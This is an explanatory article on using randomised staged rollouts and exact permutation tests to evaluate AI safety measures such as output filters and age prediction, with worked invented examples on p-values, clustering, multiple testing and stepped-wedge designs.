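# What randomised staged rollouts can show about the effect of AI safety measures

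## What is a randomised staged rollout, and why draw the order by lot?

A staged rollout introduces a new measure to some users, customers or regions before others. Software companies release many things this way because a fault that reaches a tenth of users does less damage than one that reaches everybody. If a lottery sets the order, the rollout is randomised and also serves as an experiment. Researchers can use those still waiting for the measure to estimate what would have happened without it to those that already have it.

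Suppose an AI developer runs a chatbot in eight regions and has built an output filter, a program that checks each response before the user sees it and blocks those that violate the developer's policy. The developer doesn't switch it on everywhere at once because lawyers must clear it country by country, it needs extra computing capacity, and the engineers want to see in a few places how often it blocks harmless answers. Four regions get the filter in March, and the other four are due to get it in June. In late May, when only the first four have it, somebody asks whether it works.

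Each region is a unit because it gets the filter as a whole, and a cluster because it contains many users who all get the filter on the same day. The four March regions form one wave and the four June regions another. The developer compares the two waves' rates of harmful outputs, which are responses that a fixed grading procedure labels as violating policy. The grader is often a language model. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for example, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Thinking label the last response of each conversation. A harmful output need not hurt anyone. An incident is an event of actual harm, or a serious breach, that someone detects and records. Developers usually see far fewer incidents than harmful outputs.

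Suppose harmful outputs turn out to be rarer in the March regions. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the filter did nothing. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis, the assumption of no effect, when the p-value is below 0.05. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size exists. If a rollout has 80% power to detect a halving of the rate of harmful outputs, the test will fail to detect a filter that halves the rate in one such rollout out of five. Eight regions is a small sample, even with millions of users, because an election, a school holiday or a newly popular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions) can change the rate across a whole region at once. Another million users in the same region therefore add much less information than another region would.

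### Before and after

In the simplest evaluation, the developer compares the rate before and after the filter is introduced and attributes any change to the filter. This doesn't require any regions to wait for the filter.

One problem with this is that companies tend to add safety measures after something has gone wrong. In January 2026 OpenAI began to roll out age prediction, a model that estimates from an account's behaviour whether its owner is under 18 and, if so, switches on stricter safeguards. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* that this followed cases of teenagers developing dangerous dependencies on chatbots, some with fatal outcomes. Such cases are a good reason to act, but the period just after them can be a bad time to start a comparison.

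Suppose a service averages one serious incident per quarter, the incidents occur independently, and the underlying risk never changes. About 8% of quarters will still have three or more incidents. Those quarters average 3.3 incidents, while the quarters that follow them average 1. If the company adds a new filter after each such quarter, incidents will fall by about 70% on average, even if the filter does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme value is usually followed by a less extreme one, because luck was part of what made it extreme. Using a longer baseline, such as the average of the previous two years, removes most of this effect, but the comparison then also reflects everything else that changed over those two years.

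Rates of misbehaviour can change a lot over time. Williams and colleagues graded real ChatGPT traffic from four successive models, mainly to check their forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave after release. They also compared how much the rate of each type of misbehaviour changed from week to week while one model was in service with how much it changed from one model to the next. They expressed both changes as ratios, so that a doubling and a halving count as equally large. At the median across categories, the rate changed more within a single model's deployment than between adjacent ones. Among the categories that changed most, above the 75th percentile, the larger changes came with new models. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, because its data covered too little of its time in service.

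Some of that week-to-week movement is probably sampling noise. The study drew about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's fourteen weeks, or about 14,000 a week, so a misbehaviour with a rate of ten per 100,000 would turn up once or twice a week. Williams and colleagues raise a different caveat, that updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and other adjustments during deployment confound the analysis. That is a weakness for their purpose, but it strengthens the warning for anyone judging a filter, because a before-and-after comparison would attribute to the filter the effect of a system-prompt update made in the week of its launch.

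The same paper also lists things that shift the mix of conversations, including world events, new third-party tools, privacy updates and the seasons. Graders also change, and the team had to recompute GPT-5's scores on one set of difficult prompts because OpenAI had revised its graders since first publishing results for that model.

Developers also release safety measures in bundles. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) announced homework reminders, warnings before a teenager uploads a sensitive image, extra notifications to parents about eating disorders and revised rules for how the model behaves towards minors, in addition to the age prediction already in place. If conversations about self-harm became rarer in September, any of these measures could be the reason, as could the start of the school year.

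### An order that somebody chose

Comparing the early regions with those still waiting solves much of this. Both groups have the same model updates and the same grader over the same weeks, so the developer can subtract changes that affected every region. This works if, without the measure, outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount, and the way the order was decided often gives reason to doubt that.

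In one real case, the EU's very large population went without age prediction on ChatGPT for over three months while most of the world had it. OpenAI announced the rollout on 20 January in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and said that the EU would follow "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements". Reuters described the launch as otherwise global in *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). Notes of an April meeting between OpenAI and European online-safety organisations, which Better Internet for Kids published as *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), record that the EU did not yet have the default to teen settings when a user's age was uncertain. In May, OpenAI still wrote in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) that the model "will come to the EU soon".

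Those Europeans would make a poor control group. They were waiting because of European rules, and the same rules affect many other parts of a teenager's experience online. OpenAI's blueprint lists the EU's data-protection law, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act among the frameworks already in place or shaping how services protect young people. Languages and school calendars also differ between the two groups.

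Difference-in-differences is a standard method for comparing groups that start from different levels. It subtracts the change in the group without the measure from the change in the group with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful outputs to teenagers fall from 50 to 35 per 100,000 responses outside the EU, where age prediction is in use, and from 30 to 25 in the EU. The estimated effect is (35 − 50) − (25 − 30) = −10 per 100,000. This is correct if the rate outside the EU would also have fallen by 5 without age prediction. If it would instead have fallen by one sixth, as the EU rate did, it would have reached about 42, and the effect is closer to −7. Both assumptions are reasonable, and we can't tell from these four numbers which is true. Both are wrong if something specific to Europe affected its rate during those months.

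OpenAI's August launch followed a similar pattern. According to MacRumors, in *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), the rollout was global from 18 August, with full availability in Australia expected on 8 September. A comparison that relies on one late country for three weeks can be distorted by anything else that happens there in that time.

A developer that doesn't have to wait for a regulator can get an even more misleading result by protecting the worst regions first, which is the obvious order for a safety measure. Suppose the eight regions all have the same long-run rate of 40 harmful outputs per 100,000 responses, with random monthly swings that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The developer gives the filter to the four regions with the highest rates in February. On average, those four were at about 47 that month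 and the other four at about 33. Even if the filter does nothing, both groups average 40 again in March. Difference-in-differences then gives (40 − 47) − (40 − 33), an apparent reduction of about 14, or more than a third of the normal rate. The cause is regression to the mean, which lowers the early group's rate and raises the late group's. If half of each region's February deviation carries over into March, the false effect is half as large, or about 7.

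Starting with the easy regions distorts the result in another way. If the engineers begin where the filter handles the language best, they may measure a real effect that doesn't occur in the remaining regions.

### What the lottery changes

There are 70 ways to pick which four of the eight regions get the filter early. Each is called an assignment, and a fair draw gives all 70 the same chance. A region with a bad February is then as likely to go late as early, and so is a region with strict regulators, young users or some peculiarity that nobody recorded. Averaged over the 70 assignments, the early and late groups do not differ before the filter starts. Because the developer knows every possible assignment, it can also calculate how often the draw alone would produce a difference as large as the one it observed. The exact permutation test is based on this calculation.

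The lottery balances the waves only on average, and the developer draws only once. If two of the eight regions have far higher rates than the rest, there is a 30 in 70 chance (43%) that both land in the same wave, making the comparison lopsided even though the lottery was fair. Such imbalances would mostly cancel out with thousands of regions, but with eight they are part of the uncertainty that the p-value has to reflect.

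Drawing the order by lot does not solve every problem. If the filter and the grader are built on the same underlying model, they may miss the same harmful outputs, and the measured rate of harmful outputs will then fall further than the true rate. Users determined to get a forbidden answer may also connect through a region that has no filter yet, which raises the rate there and makes the filter look more effective than it is. This is called interference, an effect of one unit's assignment on another unit's outcome.

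The UK government recommends designs of this kind for its own use of AI. In *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, it asks evaluators to explore experimental methods first and to rule out only those that are not feasible or appropriate. It reasons that whoever runs a digital system can control who gets it and when, far more easily than with new infrastructure. A lottery can decide who gets access, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. For a gradual rollout, the government suggests that randomising the timing might fit best, which is what the eight-region design does. Randomising encouragement would be pointless for a filter that nobody opts into, but it might suit parental controls, which do nothing until a parent links an account. Where random assignment is not possible, the government accepts a staggered rollout as a basis for difference-in-differences.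 This advice covers AI in central government and public services, so applying it to a company's safety measures is an extension, but the reasoning applies there with little difficulty.

The government also names conditions for a feasible experiment: a well-defined population, well-defined outcomes, an intervention that is stable over time, and a large enough sample. The output filter meets the first condition, and it meets the second as long as the grader stays the same. Stability is harder to achieve. OpenAI said at launch that it would keep refining its age-prediction model with what it learned from deployment. According to its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account's predicted category can change over time, and the proof of age that users must supply depends on their country; in Italy it may take both a selfie and an identity document. A lottery among countries would have given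 a fair estimate of the average effect of all these versions, which may differ from the effect of the version in use at the end. Eight regions will often be too small a sample, and the developer usually can't add more.

Making people wait for the filter raises ethical questions, and the government encourages evaluators to consult a review committee about them. If the developer has to stagger the rollout anyway, a lottery changes which regions wait but keeps the number of regions and the length of the wait the same. It does prevent the developer from sending the filter first to where it expects the most harm. If one region clearly has a serious problem, the developer should give that region the filter at once and draw lots among the other seven. If the developer could switch the filter on everywhere tomorrow, staggering it for an experiment lets through every harmful output that the filter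 would have stopped in the waiting regions. To justify that, the developer needs a real doubt about whether the filter works, or about what else it blocks.

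## How does an exact permutation test work, and how small can its p-value be?

Ronald Fisher introduced the exact permutation test in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) with the example of a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. He imagined giving her eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. As with four regions out of eight, there are 70 ways to choose the four milk-first cups, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right by guessing. Fisher could calculate this without knowing anything about how taste works, because the order was random.

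The same reasoning applies to a rollout in an order drawn by lot, with regions in place of cups. The test has four steps.

1. State the null hypothesis. Fisher's is sharp: the measure changed no unit's outcome at all. If that is true, a region that went early would have had exactly the same rate had it gone late, so the developer knows every region's rate under every possible draw.
2. Choose a statistic, a single number that sums up the result. The simplest is the mean rate in the regions with the measure minus the mean rate in the regions without it.
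3. List every assignment that the lottery could have produced, and calculate the statistic for each as if it had been the real one.
4. Count the assignments whose statistic is at least as extreme as the observed one. Their share of the list is the p-value.

The developer should choose the hypothesis and the statistic before seeing any results. Anyone who tries five statistics and reports the one with the smallest p-value will get false alarms more often than that p-value suggests.

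### An example with six regions

Suppose a developer randomly picks three of six regions to get an output filter. A month later, the regions with the filter have 18, 21 and 24 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns (a turn is one model response), and the regions without it have 27, 30 and 36. These numbers are invented, but Williams and colleagues measured similar rates in production traffic from GPT-5.4, with 15.9 per 100,000 turns for violent wrongdoing and 39.0 for hate.

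The mean is 21 with the filter and 31 without it, a difference of −10. There are 20 ways to choose three regions out of six. Under the sharp null hypothesis the six rates stay the same in all 20, and only the labels "early" and "late" move. If the lottery had drawn the regions with 18, 21 and 27, for instance, the difference would have been −8. The full list looks like this:

| Difference in means | −10 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
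|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of assignments | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the real assignment gives −10, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Even if the filter did nothing, there was a 1 in 20 chance that it would be randomly assigned to the three regions with the lowest rates.

This is a one-sided p-value, which counts only reductions. A two-sided p-value also allows for the possibility that the filter makes things worse, perhaps because blocked users rephrase their requests until something more harmful gets through. Hagemann (2017), in *Placebo Inference on Treatment Effects When the Number of Clusters Is Small*, defines it as twice the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, which here gives 0.10. The table gives the same answer, since two of the 20 assignments produce a difference of 10 in either direction. A one-sided test is legitimate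 if the developer committed to it before seeing the results. A developer that instead picks whichever side the results favour will find an "effect" of a useless filter in two of the 20 possible assignments, while reporting a p-value of 0.05.

Unlike many standard tests, the permutation test doesn't assume that the regions' rates follow a bell curve or vary independently of each other. If an election pushed up the rates in two neighbouring regions, those two high rates are among the six numbers that the developer reshuffles. Interference doesn't invalidate the test either, because if the filter changes nothing anywhere, as the null hypothesis assumes, it has no effect to pass on to other regions.

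### From a p-value to an interval

The developer can also use the same test to find out how large the effect might be, by applying it to hypotheses other than "no effect".

The developer can also test the hypothesis that the filter lowered the rate by exactly 5 in every region that got it. If it did, those regions would have had rates of 23, 26 and 29 without the filter. The developer replaces the observed 18, 21 and 24 with these numbers and runs the test again, comparing them with the other regions' 27, 30 and 36. The two groups overlap, so the result is no longer the most extreme on the list, and the test doesn't reject a reduction of 5. Repeating this for every possible effect and keeping those that the test doesn't reject gives a confidence interval, a method called inverting the test.

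With six regions, the two-sided p-value falls to 0.10 only if the adjusted rates in the regions with the filter are all below, or all above, the rates in the other regions. They are all below if the assumed reduction is less than 3, because the highest rate with the filter is 24 and the lowest rate without it is 27. They are all above if the assumed reduction is more than 18, because the lowest rate with the filter is 18 and the highest rate without it is 36. The 90% interval for the difference therefore runs from −18 to −3.

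The two-sided 95% interval is unbounded. It excludes an effect only if the test of that effect gives a p-value of 0.05 or less, and with 20 assignments the two-sided p-value is never below 0.10. The interval therefore includes even a reduction of 1,000 per 100,000. If the developer planned to do so from the start, it can instead report a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the reduction from the filter at 3 per 100,000 or more.

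These intervals assume that the filter lowers the rate by the same amount in every region. It may be more natural to assume that a filter removes the same share of harmful outputs everywhere. The developer then divides the treated rates by the share that gets through instead of adding a constant. The 90% interval for the share that gets through runs from 18/36 to 24/27, so the filter removes between 11% and 50% of harmful outputs. The p-value for no effect is the same under both assumptions, but the earlier intervals estimate the absolute drop in the rate, while this one estimates the proportional drop.

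### Two more regions

Now suppose the developer had eight regions and drew four to get the filter. The two extra regions have rates of 25 with the filter and 33 without it. The treated regions are then at 18, 21, 24 and 25, and the others are at 27, 30, 33 and 36. The difference in means is −9.5, slightly smaller than before, but there are now 70 possible assignments. The one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, and the two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The 95% interval is now finite and runs from −18 to −2. Its actual coverage is 97%, because the two smallest possible two-sided p-values are 2/70 and 4/70, and 4/70 is above 0.05.

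If the new treated region had a rate of 28 instead of 25, the difference in means would shrink only to −8.75. But its rate would then be higher than the 27 in one of the regions without the filter, so swapping those two regions would give an even larger reduction. Two assignments in each direction would now produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, doubling the two-sided p-value to 4/70, or 0.057. A change of 3 per 100,000 in one region would move the result across the conventional 0.05 threshold, although the evidence about the filter would be almost the same.

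The p-value also depends on how far a region is out of order. If the new treated region had a rate of 40, 12 of the 70 assignments would give a reduction at least as large as the observed one, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.34. The size of a mistake doesn't matter in Fisher's tea-tasting experiment, because each cup is either right or wrong. According to the lecture slides *Fisher’s Tea Tasting Lady*, a taster who guesses has a 16 in 70 chance of getting exactly one cup of each kind wrong. There is also one way to get every cup right, so a taster who makes this mistake has a p-value of 17/70, or 0.24.

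### The smallest p-value a design can return

No exact p-value can be smaller than one divided by the number of assignments. A developer can therefore calculate the minimum attainable p-value before launch, without any data. If a lottery picks m of N regions and every choice is equally likely, the number of assignments is

N! / (m! × (N − m)!),

where N! stands for N × (N − 1) × … × 1. For four of eight regions this is (8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70.

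Other randomisation designs allow fewer possible assignments. In a matched-pair design, the developer groups similar regions into pairs and tosses a coin within each pair, so n pairs have 2ⁿ possible assignments. In a stratified design, it sorts the regions into groups, such as large and small markets, and draws separately within each group. It can also rank all 70 assignments by how similar the two waves would be and draw only from the top ten.

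| Design | Assignments | Minimum p, one-sided | Minimum p, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pilot region among N | N | 1/N | 2/N |
| 1 pilot region among 8 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 regions | 28 | 0.036 | 0.071 |
| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.0040 | 0.0079 |
| 6 against 6 | 924 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |
| n matched pairs | 2ⁿ | 1/2ⁿ | 2/2ⁿ |
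| 4 matched pairs | 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 6 matched pairs | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 2 of 4 in each of two strata | 36 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 4 against 4, ten best-balanced assignments only | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Depending on how the lottery is designed, the smallest possible two-sided p-value for the same eight regions can thus be anywhere from 0.029 to 0.25. An even split gives the most possible assignments. With seven regions, no split can bring the two-sided p-value down to 0.05, because even three against four has only 35 assignments. Pairing, stratifying and restricting the draw all make the waves more alike but leave fewer possible assignments. This can be a worthwhile trade, but four pairs can't reach 0.05 even with a one-sided test. Staggering the start dates over more than two waves adds assignments.

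The two-sided column uses the doubling rule. Some analysts instead count every assignment whose difference is at least as large in absolute value. With equal groups the two rules give the same p-value, because every assignment has a mirror image in which the early and late regions swap places. When only two of eight regions get the filter early, there is no mirror image, so the second rule can give a p-value as low as 1/28, depending on the other rates. For example, suppose the eight rates are 18, 21, 24, 25, 27, 30, 33 and 36. Assigning the filter to the two regions with the lowest rates gives a difference of −9.7, but assigning it to the two with the highest gives +10.3, which is larger in absolute value. The p-value is then 2/28 under either rule. Rates of harmful outputs are often very high in a few regions, which makes it harder for a reduction to be the largest difference in absolute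 value.

Evaluations of a single treated place often run into this limit. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (Arroyo, 2025) compares Puerto Rico's capital, which restricted late-night alcohol sales, with six other municipalities chosen from 77 for their similarity to San Juan and the quality of their data. With seven places, the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, or 0.143. Arroyo added seven pretend start dates from the years before the law, which lowered the minimum to 1/14, or 0.071. He obtained that minimum, which is still too large to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

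San Juan also introduced the restrictions after a fatal shooting, not through random assignment, so the 1/14 only measures how unusual the city looks beside the comparisons that Arroyo chose. In a randomised rollout, the same fraction would be the known probability of a particular draw.

### Shuffle what the lottery shuffled

The test must shuffle regions rather than users, because the lottery assigned the filter to whole regions. Eight regions may contain a hundred million users, so shuffling users individually would give vastly more than 70 assignments and make far smaller p-values possible. But almost all of those assignments would give the filter to some users in a region and withhold it from others, which the lottery could not have done.

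In the example with six regions, shuffling users instead of regions makes the p-value far too small. Suppose each region contributes a million turns, each from a different user. The regions with the filter then have 630 harmful outputs and those without it have 930. If the 1,560 harmful outputs were spread over users at random, each half of the users would have about 780, with a standard deviation of about 20. The observed 630 is more than seven standard deviations lower, so shuffling users gives a p-value of less than one in a trillion, whereas shuffling regions gives 0.05.

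To see which one to believe, suppose the filter does nothing and the six regions simply have different rates. Every assignment in the table of differences is then equally likely. A difference of 4 means that one group has 720 harmful outputs and the other 840. This is three standard deviations from an even split, so a difference of 4 or more is significant at 5% in the user-shuffling test. Twelve of the 20 assignments have a difference of at least 4 in either direction, so the test's false-alarm rate is 60% instead of the supposed 5%. More users make this worse, because the random noise shrinks while the differences between regions remain.

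In medical trials that randomise whole clusters, such as clinics, schools or villages, the analyst may use only rearrangements that the trial's own randomisation could have generated (Watson, Akinyemi and Hemming, 2023, *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals*). For a simple two-group trial, these are all the ways of dividing the clusters into two groups.

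The rule also applies to restricted lotteries. A developer that drew from the ten best-balanced of the 70 assignments must compare its result with only those ten. If the most extreme of the 70 is among them, the lottery had a 1/10 chance of drawing it, but comparing the result with all 70 would give a p-value of 1/70.

A stratified draw requires shuffling within strata, which can also make an effect easier to detect. Kim and Kim (2026), in *When Do Generalized Permutation Tests Achieve Optimal Power?*, prove for large samples that shuffling within strata has more power than shuffling across them when the strata differ. If large markets have much higher rates than small ones, shuffling across strata produces many assignments with large differences unrelated to the measure, which makes a real effect harder to distinguish from chance. The proof lets the number of units grow without limit, so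 a developer with eight regions can't use it to work out how much power it would gain.

### When the list is too long, or too short

With forty customer groups, half of them early, there are about 138 billion assignments. The analyst can then draw a random sample from the list, which is known as Monte Carlo sampling. If M is the number of sampled assignments and c the number of those that are at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

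(1 + c) / (1 + M).

The added ones count the real assignment, which is also one of the possible assignments. Without them, the formula could return a p-value of zero, even though the exact p-value is never zero. Kim and Kim cite a proof that this p-value keeps its guarantee for any number of samples, so a small M reduces precision and power but doesn't cause extra false alarms. According to Watson and colleagues, analysts often use 1,000 samples or more, but 10,000 or 100,000 may be better for a final analysis. If the exact p-value is 0.04, an estimate from 1,000 samples will typically be off by about 0.006, and one from 100,000 by about 0.0006.

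If the list of possible assignments is short, sampling from it doesn't make a smaller p-value possible. In the example with six regions, 9,999 random draws would match the real assignment about 500 times, and the p-value would again be about 0.05.

When the list of possible assignments is short, one option is to report a mid-p-value, which counts the real assignment, and any others that tie with its result, as half each. Arroyo reports one for a second test, in which San Juan's result ranked 12th out of 20. The ordinary p-value is 12/20, or 0.600, and the mid-p-value is 11.5/20, or 0.575.

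The difference between the mid-p-value and the ordinary p-value matters more when there are few possible draws and the result is among the most extreme. With three regions against three, the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 0.10 and a mid-p-value of 0.05. If the filter does nothing, a developer that rejects at a mid-p-value of 0.05 will reject in two of the 20 possible draws, a false-alarm rate of 10%. With four against four and the region at 28, the mid-p-value is 0.043 instead of 0.057, and rejecting there means a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. Many people would accept that, but reporting the ordinary p-value as well is still better because it lets readers see the false-alarm rate they are accepting.

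A randomised test keeps the false-alarm rate at exactly 5% by adding a second lottery. With three against three, the developer would toss a coin whenever the result is the most extreme on the list, and reject the null hypothesis on heads. With four against four, the developer would always reject at a p-value of 2/70, and would reject with 75% probability at 4/70. The mathematics is sound, but two developers with identical data could reach opposite conclusions about a safety filter because their coins landed differently. A regulator would be right to refuse such a test, and statisticians use them mainly in theoretical work.

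### Twenty kinds of harm

The discussion so far has assumed a single outcome. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, which occurred at very different rates. For GPT-5.4, they measured 110.2 violations per 100,000 turns for sexual content and 3.7 for self-harm. A developer that cares about all 20 categories would want to test each one.

If an evaluation runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and the safety measure has no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With four regions against four and two-sided tests, it is about 44%, because each test then has a 2.9% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. In practice, tests on different categories are not independent, because the same regions supply the data for all of them, but running many tests still raises the chance of a false alarm. Watson and colleagues cite an estimate that only about half of randomised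 trials with several outcomes or treatment groups correct for this.

The best-known correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, a p-value would have to be 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or less. A comparison of four regions with four others can't produce one that small, since its minimum is 0.014 one-sided and 0.029 two-sided. A comparison of six with six can, at 0.0022 two-sided, but only for a category in which every region with the measure does better than every region without it. A single region out of order doubles the p-value to 0.0043. Holm's method is less strict for the second-smallest p-value and those after it, but its threshold for the smallest is also 0.0025, so it doesn't help either.

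Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf developed a better method for small designs, which Watson and colleagues adapted to cluster trials. For each assignment, the analyst calculates the statistic for all 20 categories and keeps only the largest. The p-value for the category with the largest observed statistic is the share of assignments whose largest statistic is at least as high. With 70 assignments, the minimum one-sided p-value is still 1/70, however many categories there are. If the test rejects the null hypothesis for that category, the analyst removes it and repeats the procedure with the other 19. Watson and colleagues also divide each statistic by a measure of its spread, since otherwise a category like sexual content would nearly always have the largest statistic. In their simulations, the method kept the chance of any false alarm at the intended level and was more efficient than the Bonferroni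 and Holm methods.

Reaching 1/70 in this way is still hard. The largest difference in any of the 20 categories under the real assignment has to exceed the largest under each of the 69 other assignments. Because the categories are noisy, at least one of those other assignments will often produce a large difference in some category by chance. The test may well miss a measure that strongly reduces only one kind of harm.

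The developer can avoid the problem by ranking the categories by importance before launch. It then tests them in that order, each at the 5% level, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Watson and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts this approach, known as gatekeeping, without any correction. But if self-harm comes first and its result isn't significant, the developer can't claim an effect on hate, even if that effect looks clear.

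One can also combine the categories into one number and run a single test. Williams and colleagues did something similar to compare two methods of forecasting misbehaviour, rather than to evaluate a safety measure. For each of nine categories, they scored their own forecasts and those of an older method against the rates observed after release, and took the difference between the scores. If neither method is better, each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. They therefore calculated the average difference for all 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs. In 24 of them, the average favoured their method at least as strongly as in the real data, which gives a one-sided p-value of 24/512, or 0.0469.

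That p-value changed as the team revised its analysis, which is a good reason not to put too much weight on it. With the forecasts the team registered before the model's release, it was 69/512, or 0.135. An improved pipeline lowered it to 3/512, or 0.006. The team then found an error that had made the older method look worse than it was, and correcting the error raised the p-value to 24/512. They had already seen the outcomes by then, and they write that the result should not be described as confirmatory. The test also assumes that the sign in each category could have fallen either way, independently of the others, but no random assignment guaranteed this.

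Applying this sign-flipping test to a rollout as if its 20 categories were 20 separate coin tosses would repeat the mistake of shuffling users. The lottery assigned regions, so each of its 70 possible draws fixes the differences in all 20 categories at once. A developer can instead average the 20 differences into one statistic and shuffle the regions, which gives a minimum p-value of 1/70. Watson and colleagues dislike such composites because the weights are arbitrary and the average hides which outcomes changed.

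### No effect anywhere, or no effect on average

The analysis so far tests the sharp null hypothesis that the measure had no effect in any region. If the test rejects it, the developer can conclude that the measure had an effect in at least one region. But developers usually want to know whether the measure lowers the rate on average, and a filter can greatly raise the rate in some regions and lower it in others while leaving the average unchanged.

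Suppose all eight regions have a rate of about 30 without the filter. In each region that gets it, the filter is equally likely to lower the rate far below 30 or raise it just as far above, so its average effect is zero. The probability that the rate falls in all four treated regions is 1/2⁴, or 1/16. If this happens, every treated region has a lower rate than every untreated one, and the exact test returns its smallest one-sided p-value, 0.014. This result would occur 1.4% of the time if the filter had no effect in any region, but here it occurs 6.25% of the time. The small p-value is valid evidence that the filter changed the rates, but not that it lowers them on average.

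Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation Inference with a Finite Number of Heterogeneous Clusters*, proves an upper bound on how often the test returns its most extreme result in one direction when the null hypothesis is true. The proof assumes that each cluster's result is drawn from a normal distribution. Under the null hypothesis, these distributions all have the same mean, but their spreads can differ by any amount.

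| Design | Chance of the most extreme result under the sharp null | Hagemann's upper bound under the average null |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 0.05 | 0.172 |
| 4 against 4 | 0.014 | 0.090 |
| 5 against 5 | 0.0040 | 0.046 |
| 6 against 6 | 0.0011 | 0.023 |
| 8 against 8 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |

The bounds are slightly pessimistic. Hagemann's computations suggest that the true limit for two equal groups of n clusters is 1/2ⁿ, which for four clusters per group is the same 1/16 as in the erratic filter example. Either way, a test of the average effect needs more clusters. A test at 10% needs at least four clusters per group, a one-sided test at 5% needs five, a two-sided test at 5% needs six, and a test at about 1% needs eight.

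To use such a test, the developer compares the ordinary one-sided p-value with a stricter cut-off. For a 10% test with four against four, the cut-off is 0.0428. The eight-region example passes both with complete separation (p = 0.014) and in the version with the region at 28 (p = 0.029). For a 5% test with five against five, the cut-off is 0.0158, so the result must be among the three most extreme of 252. With twelve against twelve, the cut-off is 0.0491, which is so close to 5% that the correction hardly matters.

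A fair lottery rules out some of these worst cases. Regions with little traffic have noisier rates. At 30 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, a region with a million turns will have about 300, give or take 17, while one with 20,000 turns will have about 6, give or take 2 or 3. Hagemann's worst case occurs when all the noisy clusters are in the same group. If the noise comes from the regions themselves, a lottery seldom puts all the noisy ones in the same group, and the p-value already allows for the draws in which it does. If the safety measure makes rates erratic, as the imaginary filter does, the noisy regions are always the treated ones, so a lottery can't prevent the worst case.

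Hagemann's earlier paper on placebo inference describes a similar procedure that performed well in simulations with as few as three treated and three untreated clusters. The analyst pretends that each possible set of clusters received the treatment and compares the real difference with these placebo differences. If the two groups have different sizes, the analyst also rescales each placebo difference to allow for unequal spreads. But Hagemann's proof requires either that the number of clusters grows with the sample or that the clusters are very similar. His later paper drops both conditions but needs at least four clusters in each group. Three treated and three untreated regions may therefore be enough to test the average effect if the regions are very similar and the measure works in roughly the same way in all of them, which a developer would have trouble arguing if its regions ranged from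 Iceland to India.

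## What does staggering the start dates add, and what does it cost?

In the eight-region rollout, the comparison ends in June, when the second wave gets the filter and every region has it. A developer can instead introduce the filter in several waves, a week or a month apart, and choose the order of the regions by lottery. Each region starts without the filter, switches once, and keeps it to the end. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge design because the switching dates form a staircase on a grid. They value it most when they can't reach every cluster at once, or when the participating communities want all clusters to get the treatment before the trial ends, according to *Novel Methods for the Analysis of Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials* (Kennedy-Shaffer, De Gruttola and Lipsitch, 2019). A gradual safety rollout usually meets both conditions.

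### Four regions, five weeks

The table shows a rollout in which one more region gets the filter each week. The numbers are invented rates of harmful outputs per 100,000 responses, and bold marks the weeks with the filter.

| Region | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | **33** | **31** | **29** | **27** |
| B | 46 | 44 | **37** | **35** | **33** |
| C | 38 | 36 | 34 | **27** | **25** |
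| D | 44 | 42 | 40 | 38 | **31** |

The regions start at different levels. Every region's rate falls by 2 a week for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as a series of model updates, and the filter lowers the rate by another 5 from its first week onward. The table contains no random noise, so a method that doesn't return −5 is making a wrong or incomplete comparison.

The simplest method pools all the numbers. The ten bold ones average 30.8 and the other ten 40.2, which suggests a reduction of 9.4, almost twice the true effect. The bold numbers come on average two weeks later than the others, so the general decline alone contributes −4, and the regions' different levels contribute the remaining −0.4. A lottery can't remove the error from the decline, because in every possible order the weeks with the filter come later than the weeks without it. An exact permutation test of the pooled difference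 would still have the right false-alarm rate, since the same −4 appears under all 24 orders, but the estimate would be wrong under all of them.

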